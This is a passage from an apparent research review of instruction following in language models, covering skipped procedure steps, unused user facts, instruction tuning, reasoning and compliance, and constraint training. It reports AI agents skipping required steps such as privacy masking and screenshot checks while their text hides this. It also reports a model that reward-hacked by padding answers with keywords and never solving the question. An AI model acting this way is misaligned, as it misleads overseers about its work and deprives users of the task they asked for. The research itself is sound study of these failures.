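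The final text gave little sign of whether a model had complied. Nine people saw only the text, and by majority vote they correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions.

Newer agents also skip steps. *VISTA* (2026) tested coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on building web applications from designs. The agents had instructions to look at a screenshot before writing each page and to check the page against the design afterwards. They generally used the required software, but 73.0% of runs contained no page-by-page check. Codex can read images, yet in 71.1% of its runs it never opened a screenshot.

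*MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks with written procedures, and none reached very high compliance. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent had skipped a required tool call or one that other steps depended on. Weaker models often changed records before looking anything up.

### Why would a model skip a step it agreed to?

Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards models for text people prefer. If raters see only the text, a model that promises to mask personal data gets the same reward whether or not it does so. This fits the difference between 97% and 4%, since recording reasons produces text that raters may like, whereas masking is extra work they can't see.

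Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable under such training. If the reward depends only on text, two models can earn the maximum reward while behaving differently, so the reward can't guarantee that either one follows the procedure. This doesn't show that models will usually skip steps, so Shin adds the assumption that training favours shortcuts when the reward is the same.

The proof also doesn't apply to training that rewards actions, as the bandit training by Schmied and colleagues did. Shin accepts this and recommends rewarding the process itself. But none of the experiments varied the reward, so the only evidence for this explanation is that it fits the results.

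Models often give reasons for their decisions without being asked, which could explain much of the same pattern. The audit-trail instruction may therefore have required little change in behaviour. Running the task without this instruction would show how much of the 97% came from following it. In the skills study, models that hadn't seen the instructions still earned between 19 and 60 points for following them.

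The structure of the tasks may also matter. A model has to read a file to report on it accurately, but it can analyse personal data without masking it. Each report also becomes part of the text the model reads before its next action, and may remind it of the procedure. Asking the model to print the masked data before analysing it might therefore help, but this wouldn't settle whether rewards are the cause, because the reward explanation also predicts more compliance when a step is visible. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models and reward only one for completing the logged steps.

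*The Instruction Gap* (2026) suggests that instructions compete for attention with long passages of retrieved text. In its tests of business tasks, GPT-5 broke instructions 660 times, compared with 812 for o4-mini and 1,061 for DeepSeek R1. These totals show that some models follow instructions better than others, but not that attention is the reason. The success of a single correction, which puts the instruction at the end of the conversation, would fit the attention explanation.

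Other failures are ordinary mistakes in execution. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task in which the number of words per sentence had to form a palindrome, such as 5, 8, 8, 5. Claude Opus 4.7 explained the pattern correctly, then drafted, counted and revised its sentences, but two of the three pairs that should have matched in length still differed by one word. It had clearly tried to follow the instruction, whereas when a model skips a privacy step, the log contains no attempt.

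### Facts the model remembers but does not use

A user may also tell a model something that should affect its later answers without giving an explicit instruction. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether models use such information, with 1,000 facts and preferences belonging to 50 invented users. For each one, a "Know" test asked about it directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" An "Act" test gave the model a task where the fact or preference mattered but was not mentioned, such as planning a spring picnic for a user with a pollen allergy.

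The researchers report the conditional execution rate, which is how often a model acts on the information it remembers, and call it the "utilization rate". When users had stated their preferences directly, GPT-4o remembered 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it remembered. Gemini 3.1 Flash remembered 99.5% and acted on 71.9% of those. Models were least likely to act on medical information. Information about emotional difficulties had the second-lowest rate, although models remembered it better than any other kind.

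The Act test may understate how often models used what they remembered. A response passed only if GPT-5 judged that it reflected the user's preference better than a response from the same model with no memory of them. If the model without memory happened to suggest an indoor picnic, an equally suitable suggestion from the model with memory could fail.

GPT-4o-mini acted on remembered preferences more often when it was given shorter and clearer information. It acted on only 16.3% of them when its prompt contained the whole conversation history, but on 54.6% with Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant. Both rates are averaged over direct and indirect ways of stating the preferences.

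Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first put the original piece of conversation into the prompt for the Act test. If this led to a pass, they classified the case as a retrieval failure, because Mem0 had not supplied the right passage. If the model still failed, they stated the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". A pass at this point meant a comprehension failure, and another fail meant an application failure. The results were:

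| How the user expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied by behaviour | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

The model therefore failed to use a plainly stated preference in about 117 cases. That is roughly 6% of the 1,800 or so preferences it had remembered, judging by the accuracy figures. For this model, stating the relevant fact clearly would have closed most of the gap between what it knew and what it did.

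The label "comprehension failure" is questionable when the user stated the preference directly. If a user says they get hay fever every spring and the model later recalls this when asked, it probably understood the sentence. It may have failed to notice that the hay fever mattered for planning a picnic. That would be a failure to act on knowledge, so the 16.2% figure may underestimate application failures.

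A plain statement of a preference also leaves the model to infer what it should do. "Avoid places with a lot of pollen" is a more direct instruction than "This user has a pollen allergy". Feng and colleagues did not test the more direct wording, which might have corrected some of the remaining failures.

### Rules that agents can state but not carry out

*ICLWorld* (2026) tests more recent agents on computer and robot tasks that depend on a rule supplied with the task. Without the rule, agents succeeded in at most 8.1% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. In 54 tasks where a video presented the rule, agents answered a question about it before acting. When they identified the rule correctly, they still failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases.

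GLM-5.3-Flash answered every question about the robot rules correctly but succeeded in only 5.9% of the runs. Some of these failures may come from the difficulty of controlling a robot, since an agent might understand a rule and try to follow it but drop the object.

The computer tasks give a better comparison because each one came with three versions of the rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, completed 48.6% of the tasks under each of two versions and 75.7% under the third. These percentages are consistent with 18, 18 and 28 successes on 37 tasks, which would mean that Astra completed at least ten tasks under the third version that it failed under the first. Some rules may require harder actions, but *ICLWorld* also links the differences to how far a rule departs from what the agent would otherwise do.

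## Does instruction training help a model use what it knows?

A model that can state a rule but doesn't act on it may need more practice at following instructions, which instruction tuning provides. Tuning could add abilities that the base model lacked, or it could train the model to use its existing abilities when instructed. In the second case, tuning would narrow the knowing-doing gap without adding new abilities.

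### Replacing demonstrations with instructions

Base models can pick up a task from demonstrations, and Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, used this to estimate what they could already do. They then compared the results with those of instruction-tuned versions that saw no demonstrations. In all, they tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, with up to 37 kinds of task in the training data. Some of the 21 tests came from the tuning tasks and others were unlike anything in them. These are some of the scores for Llama 2 13B:

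| Test | Guessing | Base model | Base model with demonstrations | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | – | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Causal judgement | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
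| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| SNLI (the same, with image captions) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

On the first five tests, the tuned model did about as well as the base model with demonstrations, and it failed where the base model failed. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between the two models' scores. The rank correlation calculated from their published scores is about 0.68 across all 21 tests, where 1 would mean that the tests had the same order of difficulty for both models. Some of this correlation could come from the scoring, since any model scores low on the translation scale. But the correlation is still about 0.70 for the 14 tests with fixed answer options, after subtracting the score for guessing.

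Another experiment gives more direct evidence that tuning replaces demonstrations. The researchers trained some models to take a question without demonstrations and write two demonstrations of the task before answering. They then put those demonstrations into the base model's prompt. With them, the base version of Llama 2 13B solved 52% of the GSM8K problems, although the tuning data contained no GSM8K problems.

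MNLI and SNLI don't fit this account. The tuned model did far better on them than the base model with demonstrations, and the obvious reason is that the tuning data included both tasks. To check this, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tuned a model on data without tasks of this kind. It scored 51.2% on MNLI, lower than before but still about 10 points above the base model with demonstrations. On QNLI, a related test where guessing gives 50%, it scored 66.3% and the base model scored 51.5%.

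Tuning on other tasks may have taught the model something useful for these tests, or the base model may already have had an ability that the demonstrations didn't bring out. Either way, a base model's score with one set of demonstrations isn't a reliable upper limit on what it can do after tuning.

Tuning can also make a model's measured performance worse. The tuned version of Mistral 7B solved 1.9% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 62.3% for the base version with demonstrations. In related tests, the tuned model tended to add extra text that made its answers hard to score.

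### Knowledge inside the model and performance outside it

If tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use, a model's internal states should contain about as much information before tuning as after. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. Some pairs tested grammar ("Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter"), and others tested meaning ("A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture").

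The researchers tested base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B in English, Chinese and German. They trained linear probes to identify the acceptable sentences from the models' hidden states and treated the probes' results as a measure of competence. To measure performance, they asked the models to choose between the two options.

A probe can score well by exploiting quirks of the data, so He and colleagues also trained probes on random numbers assigned to each sentence. They adjusted the results as follows:

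adjusted score = probe's score × 2 × (1 − score with random numbers)

If the random numbers give 0.5, which is chance, the score stays the same. If they give more, the score falls.

For syntax, the probes averaged 97%, but the models averaged only 56.1% when asked grammar questions. Much of this difference may come from the test, since the probes learned from thousands of labelled sentences while the models had to answer a question in an unfamiliar format. Comparing the models before and after tuning is fairer because the measures stay the same. Tuning did not significantly change the probes' scores, so the models knew about as much as before. But they got significantly better at answering the grammar questions, which brought their performance closer to their knowledge.

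Tuning barely changed either measure on the meaning questions. He and colleagues conclude that tuning doesn't fundamentally improve a model's understanding. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of question had different formats. The grammar questions required "1" or "2" as an answer, which small base models also struggled with in Chen and Jumelet's test. The meaning questions asked which word was likely to come next, which is what a base model already predicts. Tuning may therefore have helped only where the format was unfamiliar.

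### Following instructions after seeing only responses

An earlier study, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), suggested that models learn much of the link between instructions and responses before instruction tuning begins. The researchers deleted the instructions from a standard set of 1,030 instructions and responses, then trained Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on what remained, so nothing in the training showed which response belonged to which instruction.

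The researchers then gave the models everyday requests, and another language model compared their answers with those of normally tuned versions. The response-trained Llama won 43.3% of its comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the base model won 2.4%. The results were similar for OLMo (43.7% and 4.7%), whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data in its original training.

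Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model already associates instructions with suitable responses, but assigns all such responses a lower probability than other text. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", for example, it may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". To test this, they checked whether models assigned a higher probability to the correct response than to a response to a different instruction. The base version of Llama did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. This test is fairly easy because a model could pass it by matching the topic. After a request about tiramisu, a response about tiramisu is likelier than one about tax returns.

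Even training on unsuitable responses helped. Llama won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems and 23.7% after training only on maths problems, although training on chess games didn't help. Without further training, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons when the researchers combined its predictions with three handwritten rules. These rules gradually made the response more likely to end, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts.

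A model that answers a request instead of continuing it avoids the most basic form of task substitution, which was common in GPT-2. But these comparisons measured the overall quality of answers, not whether the models followed every detail of the request. A model could write a good recipe and still exceed the request's 50-word limit.

### A better choice of task, but the same ceiling

These studies support a simple account of instruction tuning. A base model gets most of its abilities from its original training on text. It may also represent the task in an instruction, but that representation has too little influence on what the model writes next. Instruction tuning strengthens this influence, so the model is more likely to attempt the right task. The tuning doesn't supply methods the model lacks or make individual steps more accurate, so what the model can do at its best stays about the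 same.

This also fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that instruction vectors work much better in tuned models, and that some can make a base model perform the task. If the argument is right, tuning should help little with tasks the base model can't do even when given demonstrations.

The argument would be wrong if a tuned model could do a task that its base version couldn't do with any prompt, and nothing in the tuning data taught that task. The MNLI and QNLI results are possible examples, but researchers would need to try many more prompts on the base model to confirm this. Another counterexample would be information that a probe could find only after tuning. He et al. found no significant change of this kind, but they tested only grammar and simple concepts.

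Evidence that tuning reduces execution slips in tasks a model was already attempting would also count against the argument. To check this, researchers could adapt the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues by giving a base model enough demonstrations to make it start adding the numbers, then comparing its accuracy at each step with a tuned version's. If the tuned version made fewer mistakes per step, tuning would have done more than select the task.

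Even if the argument holds for these models, it may not hold for all instruction tuning. The training sets were small. Hewitt and colleagues used 1,030 examples, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues used 20,000 for each model in their main comparison. Larger sets often include worked reasoning that is rare in ordinary text, and models could learn new methods from it. Reinforcement learning may also add abilities, because it rewards results instead of teaching a model to imitate responses. In the bandit experiments, for example, it led models to try more buttons.

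### When better reasoning comes with worse compliance

Training a model to reason before it answers can reduce execution slips, as Qwen3's running totals suggested. But several 2025 studies suggest that this training can also make a model worse at following instructions.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems. Each problem came with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. The best model, Qwen3 14B, met all the constraints in 50.7% of its responses.

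To see whether reasoning training was responsible, the researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. Some versions imitated the written reasoning of a stronger model, some learned through reinforcement learning, and some did both. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, and one version also gave a small reward for marking where the reasoning began and ended. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

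| Training | Met all constraints | Average score on maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for marking the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Imitation halved the number of responses that met all the constraints on how to answer, from 67 of 420 to 33, while the model's maths scores rose. The other three models met all the constraints in only 9% to 10% of their responses to begin with, and the number of such responses fell by no more than nine out of 420 in any of them, which could be chance.

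Some of Fu and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their claim that there is a general trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. Across the 23 models, those that reasoned better generally also followed instructions better. The seven models that met the constraints most often solved 67% to 73% of the problems when there were no constraints, while the seven that met them least often solved 27% to 65%.

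The researchers also point out that small models rarely solved a problem and met its constraints in the same response. That would happen even if solving problems and meeting constraints were unrelated. Qwen3 0.6B solved 32% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints in 28% of its responses. If the two were independent, it would do both in about 9% of responses, only solve the problem in 23%, and only meet the constraints in 19%.

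### Does longer reasoning make a model forget the instruction?

Fu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning puts more text between the constraint and the final answer, which weakens the constraint's influence. Compliance was lower when chains of thought were longer, but difficult problems may cause both. The researchers therefore made one small model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it would have stopped. Its compliance fell steadily as they added more.

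The researchers also tried repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning. This raised the share of Qwen3 32B's responses that met all the constraints from 43.8% to 59.3%. The repetition gave the model no new information, so it must have been able to follow many of the constraints it had broken. A well-placed instruction can therefore narrow the gap between what a model knows and what it does. But the share of problems the model solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, and for Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B it fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Some of this drop may come from interrupting the reasoning, because the researchers also added "Wait" before the repeated constraints.

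In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of the 14 models they compared followed instructions less well when prompted to reason step by step. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints such as "write at least 400 words". Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

The researchers read the responses to see what had changed. Reasoning sometimes helped with structure or unusual wording. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told to repeat the user's request before answering, and did so only when its reasoning mode was on. In other cases, reasoning led models to focus on the content and overlook a word limit, or to add a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

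Li and colleagues also measured how much attention a model paid to the constraints while writing its answer. Reasoning usually lowered that attention. The drop is partly unavoidable, because a model's attention weights always add up to 1 and reasoning gives it more text to attend to. But in Qwen2.5 1.5B, attention fell further on average when reasoning made compliance worse. Unlike Fu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance, so length alone doesn't seem to explain why compliance falls.

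They tested four remedies:

- **Demonstrations** of corrected responses had mixed results on IFEval and greatly lowered the scores of several Llama models.
- **Reviewing its own answer** helped 11 of the 14 models on IFEval. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above the 63.6% it had scored without reasoning. But on ComplexBench, a test with more complicated instructions, this made 10 models worse.
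- **Letting the model choose** whether to reason helped most models, although they often chose to reason when it wasn't necessary.
- **A separate classifier** that decided when the model should reason gave the most consistent gains. It raised Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 69.7%, which was still lower than its score with no reasoning at all. Each model also needed its own classifier.

### Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

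Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can be misleading because their training may differ in other ways. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) illustrates this with a different kind of behaviour, which it calls "warm restraint". It found large losses only between models that developers had trained separately. When the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models without changing their weights, none got significantly worse and three got significantly better.

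In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) did the same with instruction following, using IFEval and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Reasoning lowered the models' pass rate by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. But between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and these changes mostly offset each other.

Reasoning helped with constraints that required planning, such as counting or coordinating parts across a whole response, but made models worse at constraints on exact wording or form. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, which could have exaggerated the difference. But four Hunyuan models showed the same pattern, even though reasoning raised their overall scores. The loss in exactness was much smaller among final answers of similar length, so part of it came from changes in length.

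This pattern makes sense if reasoning helps a model work out a complicated response but can make it less likely to follow a simple rule. In the sorting example, reasoning could help the model put forty words in the right order but make it more likely to add an explanation when told to write only the list.

Results from business tasks also show that reasoning doesn't always make compliance worse. In *The Instruction Gap*, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,094 instructions with reasoning on, 9% fewer than the 1,202 it broke with reasoning off. The paper reports that reasoning improves compliance across model families, but Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off broke only 731, fewer than most of the reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge, so its own result is less reliable.

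Models have more trouble following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the language, format and length of the reasoning in open models including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Even the best model complied less than 25% of the time, and compliance was lower on harder tasks. One possible reason is that reasoning training often rewards only the final answer, not whether the reasoning follows instructions. *ReasonIF* proposes splitting the reasoning over several turns or training models on examples of compliant reasoning.

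None of these tests covers the leading models of 2026. Senthil Kumar's is from June 2026, but it used Qwen3, which Fu and colleagues had tested a year earlier. The small losses in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the gain in Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that the conflict isn't inevitable. High compliance in newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8's results with agent skills, doesn't show that the conflict has disappeared, because a model could score well and still follow some instructions better with reasoning switched off.

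## Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Training may make a model better at following instructions in general, or only at following the kinds it has practised. For example, a model that learns to sort words by their last letter when prompted might cope better with new wordings and constraints, such as a request to write the sorted list in capitals. It might also get better at a different task, such as translation. Its knowing-doing gap might even shrink in another domain, so that in a bandit test it presses the button it has calculated to be best. Researchers have often tested transfer to new constraints and new tasks, but have rarely tested whether a smaller gap carries over to other domains.

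### Tasks left out of training

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a 137-billion-parameter Google base model on 62 datasets rewritten as instructions. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by task type and trained several versions, each leaving out a different group. The version they tested on translation, for example, had seen no translation tasks during instruction tuning. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw demonstrations, although this count uses the best of several wordings for each FLAN instruction.

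FLAN improved much less on tasks that hardly need an instruction. On seven tests that mostly involved finishing a sentence or paragraph, it beat its base model on only three. This fits the idea that instruction tuning mainly helps a model attempt the right task, since a base model continues text without being told to. Instruction tuning also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

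*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes T0, a model trained in a similar way that often outperformed models many times its size. In 2022, Wang, Mishra and colleagues ran a much larger test in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, for which they collected 1,616 tasks with written instructions. They trained T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on 757 of these tasks to produce Tk-Instruct, then tested it on 119 English tasks from categories it had not been trained on. Each prompt contained a task definition and two demonstrations.

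To estimate how well a model could do, the researchers also trained a copy of T5 directly on the test tasks, with 1,000 examples of each. The scores below measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, with a maximum of 100:

| Model or method | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a demonstration | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 30.2 |
| T0 | 32.3 |
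| GPT-3 | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks (estimated upper bound) | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct scored 12.3 points below the estimated upper bound, closing about 72% of the gap between untuned T5 and that bound. Some of the remaining gap may come from the scoring, because a model trained on the test tasks also learns how their reference answers are worded. People rated Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference answers in 77% of cases.

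T0 did only slightly better than untuned T5, although it had the same number of parameters and had also been trained on many tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that their prompts were too different in style from those T0 was trained on. Their definitions averaged 57 words, compared with 25 in the collection of prompts used to train T0. A model's gains can therefore carry over to new tasks when the instructions are in one style, but mostly disappear when they are in another.

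Tk-Instruct's scores rose steadily as the researchers added training tasks, but using thousands of examples of each task instead of 64 made little difference. None of these experiments established what the models knew about the test tasks before training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from narrowing the gap between what the models knew and what they did.

### From demonstrations to instructions

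A prompt can specify the same task with a definition or with demonstrations, and a model that learns to use one doesn't necessarily learn to use the other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained versions of T5 with 3 billion parameters on different kinds of prompt and tested each version on unseen tasks:

| Prompts in training | Tested with definition only | Tested with two demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
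| Name of dataset and task category | 33.3 | 23.0 |
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| Two demonstrations only | 22.4 | 49.3 |
| Definition and two demonstrations | 42.1 | 49.0 |

The model trained only on demonstrations scored 22.4 when it had to rely on a definition, worse than the model trained with only task names. It had apparently learned to use examples but not definitions. Training on both kinds of prompt solved most of the problem.

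Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, found a similar split in models they hadn't trained. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama 2 chat models. In one task, a model saw five pairs of numbers produced by a rule such as *y* = 20*x* − 13 and had to work out *y* for a new *x*. GPT-4 Turbo was right 30% of the time from the pairs alone and 96% of the time when given the rule.

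This large gain from an instruction doesn't show that the instruction closed a knowing-doing gap, because GPT-4 Turbo may not have worked out the rule from the pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked the models to state the rules themselves. A model's ability to state the rules was generally unrelated to how well it learned from demonstrations. Some models used demonstrations effectively but couldn't explain the rule they seemed to follow.

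In another task, models translated invented words into colours (*lug* meant *blue*, for example). GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 7B gained more from rules they had written themselves than from the true rules, even though their own were sometimes wrong. When given word lists and a grammar summary for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, most of the models struggled to use them to translate.

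These models are now old, and newer ones may connect the three abilities better. But the results fit those of Davidson and colleagues, who found that instructions and demonstrations of the same task relied on mostly different attention heads. A model could therefore get better at following instructions without getting better at learning from examples or explaining what it does.

### New constraints

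Later experiments used reinforcement learning to teach models to meet constraints. IFEval, the prompt set on which Li and colleagues found that reasoning lowered compliance, contains 25 kinds of constraint. Developers often train models on the same kinds, so a model may score well only because it was trained on them.

To test this, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025) created IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 new kinds of constraint. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every *n*th word to be in French. Leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4, scored below 50%, whereas many models scored over 80% on IFEval. The researchers attribute the difference to overfitting, but they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so a model trained on neither set of constraints would probably still do worse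 on IFBench.

Their training experiments give better evidence. They wrote 29 further kinds of constraint, added the 25 from IFEval, and kept all 58 IFBench constraints out of training. Each training prompt combined an ordinary request with several constraints, and a program checked whether the response met each one. The reward was

reward = sum over all constraints of (check × multiplier × weight)

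where the check is 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. With multipliers and weights of 1, a response that meets two of three constraints earns a reward of 2. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

For Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for IFBench, but its results list that score for a Qwen model.) The IFBench gain is larger in points, but it is 26% of the points Tülu had been missing, compared with 59% on IFEval.

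This shows transfer to new constraints, though not to very different ones. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to cover skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting, and IFBench tests the same skills. Within IFBench, Tülu improved most on constraints about words, from 7.0 to 48.1, and least on those about counting, from 45.3 to 53.1. Counting errors are often mistakes in carrying out an instruction, which a greater willingness to follow instructions wouldn't correct.

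Several changes to the training made the gains carry over more widely:

- Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, although no test prompt had more than three.
- A greater variety of constraints helped on IFBench, while adding more of the IFEval constraints made little difference there.
- Models did worse when the numbers in training didn't overlap with those in the test, for example when they had practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then faced limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test numbers worked as well as training on exactly the same range, and often better.

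Pyatkin and colleagues also left whole categories of constraint out of training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out formatting or capitalisation hardly changed it. Tülu may have learned formatting and capitalisation from the other constraints, but it had little left to learn about formatting because it already met 94% of the formatting constraints before training.

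Scores on familiar constraints poorly predicted scores on new ones. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained two versions of Tülu on the same prompts, one with reinforcement learning and the other with pairs of better and worse responses. The reinforcement learning version scored 10 points higher than the other on IFEval but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench.

Experiments suggest that constraint training also helps models in longer conversations. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports training Qwen3 4B on about 900 expert-written examples, each with a single request and response. The model's score rose by 8.4 points on one outside test and by 10.1 on another, which uses conversations of several turns. On the part of that second test about remembering earlier instructions, its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. This may be because an instruction at the start of a conversation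 acts like a constraint on every later response, but the paper leaves this explanation for future work.

Current mainstream models still don't reliably handle prompts with two to six constraints, according to *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), which describes how one open model was trained. That model's training included a stage of reinforcement learning on such prompts.

### When constraints crowd out the question

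The training that produced Tülu's gains also lowered its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a trained model had to solve a maths problem about a flower shop, write at least 972 words, highlight six sections and include several unrelated keywords. It repeated the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It also resembles task substitution, because the model replaced the user's question with a list of checks. A test that measured only whether responses met the constraints would count much of this as better instruction following.

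Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent it with a second model that scored the overall quality of each response. If a response met any constraints, its reward rose by 1 when its quality score was above 7 and fell by 0.5 otherwise. The results for Tülu were:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
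| Reward for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The researchers describe the combined version as only slightly worse at following instructions, but it kept less than a quarter of the gain on new constraints. Shorter training may partly explain the drop, since they report this version after 1,100 updates and typically trained for about 2,000. Still, much of the original gain on IFBench may have depended on sacrificing the quality of the model's answers.

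### Do other abilities improve too?

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, used a broader reward from the start. A program checked constraints on length, format and keywords, while a reasoning model judged constraints on content and style. They trained two models on 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each:

| Test | Tülu 3 before | Tülu 3 after | R1-Distill 7B before | R1-Distill 7B after |
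|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| Multi-IF, third turn of a conversation | 40.3 | 54.0 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 7.9 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 78.8 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Omni-MATH (harder maths) | 11.4 | 12.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 36.4 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 67.4 | 67.9 | 21.5 | 32.2 |

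The models improved on most kinds of constraint in IFEval, including some they weren't trained on, though they improved more on those in the training data. They also did better in multi-turn conversations and in other languages, although all the training prompts were single requests in English.

AlpacaEval scores fell sharply for Pyatkin and colleagues but not here. The judge of content and style probably helped, but the starting points also differed. Peng and colleagues began with an earlier version of Tülu that scored only 7.9, so its score had less room to fall. When they removed the judge and rewarded only the constraints that a program could check, Tülu's score fell from 63 before training to 59 after it on CFBench, which tests a wider range of constraints.

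Peng and colleagues conclude that this training leaves general abilities unaffected, and most of the scores support them. But if better instruction following also helped models carry out other tasks they already knew, we would expect consistent gains in maths and reasoning. The changes on three of the four tests were between −1.4 and +4.6 points. R1-Distill's larger rise on BBH started from an unusually low score for a model of its size, so the model may just have begun to give answers in a form that the scoring program could read.

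*MDP-GRPO* (2026), which trained models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, makes an even more modest claim, that compliance improved "without severely degrading general capabilities". *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), however, reports some improvement. It trained Command R7B only on instruction-following prompts, yet the model's score rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on a standard maths test and by 3.7 to 4.3 points on the 2024 AIME, which is about one more of that competition's 30 problems.

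Even if these gains are reliable, better instruction following may not explain them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a model judging the responses, improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths problems with checked answers. Many kinds of reinforcement learning may therefore bring out mathematical ability that a model already has. To show that instruction following is responsible, researchers would need to compare constraint training with equally long training on prompts without constraints.

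### Does a smaller gap carry over?

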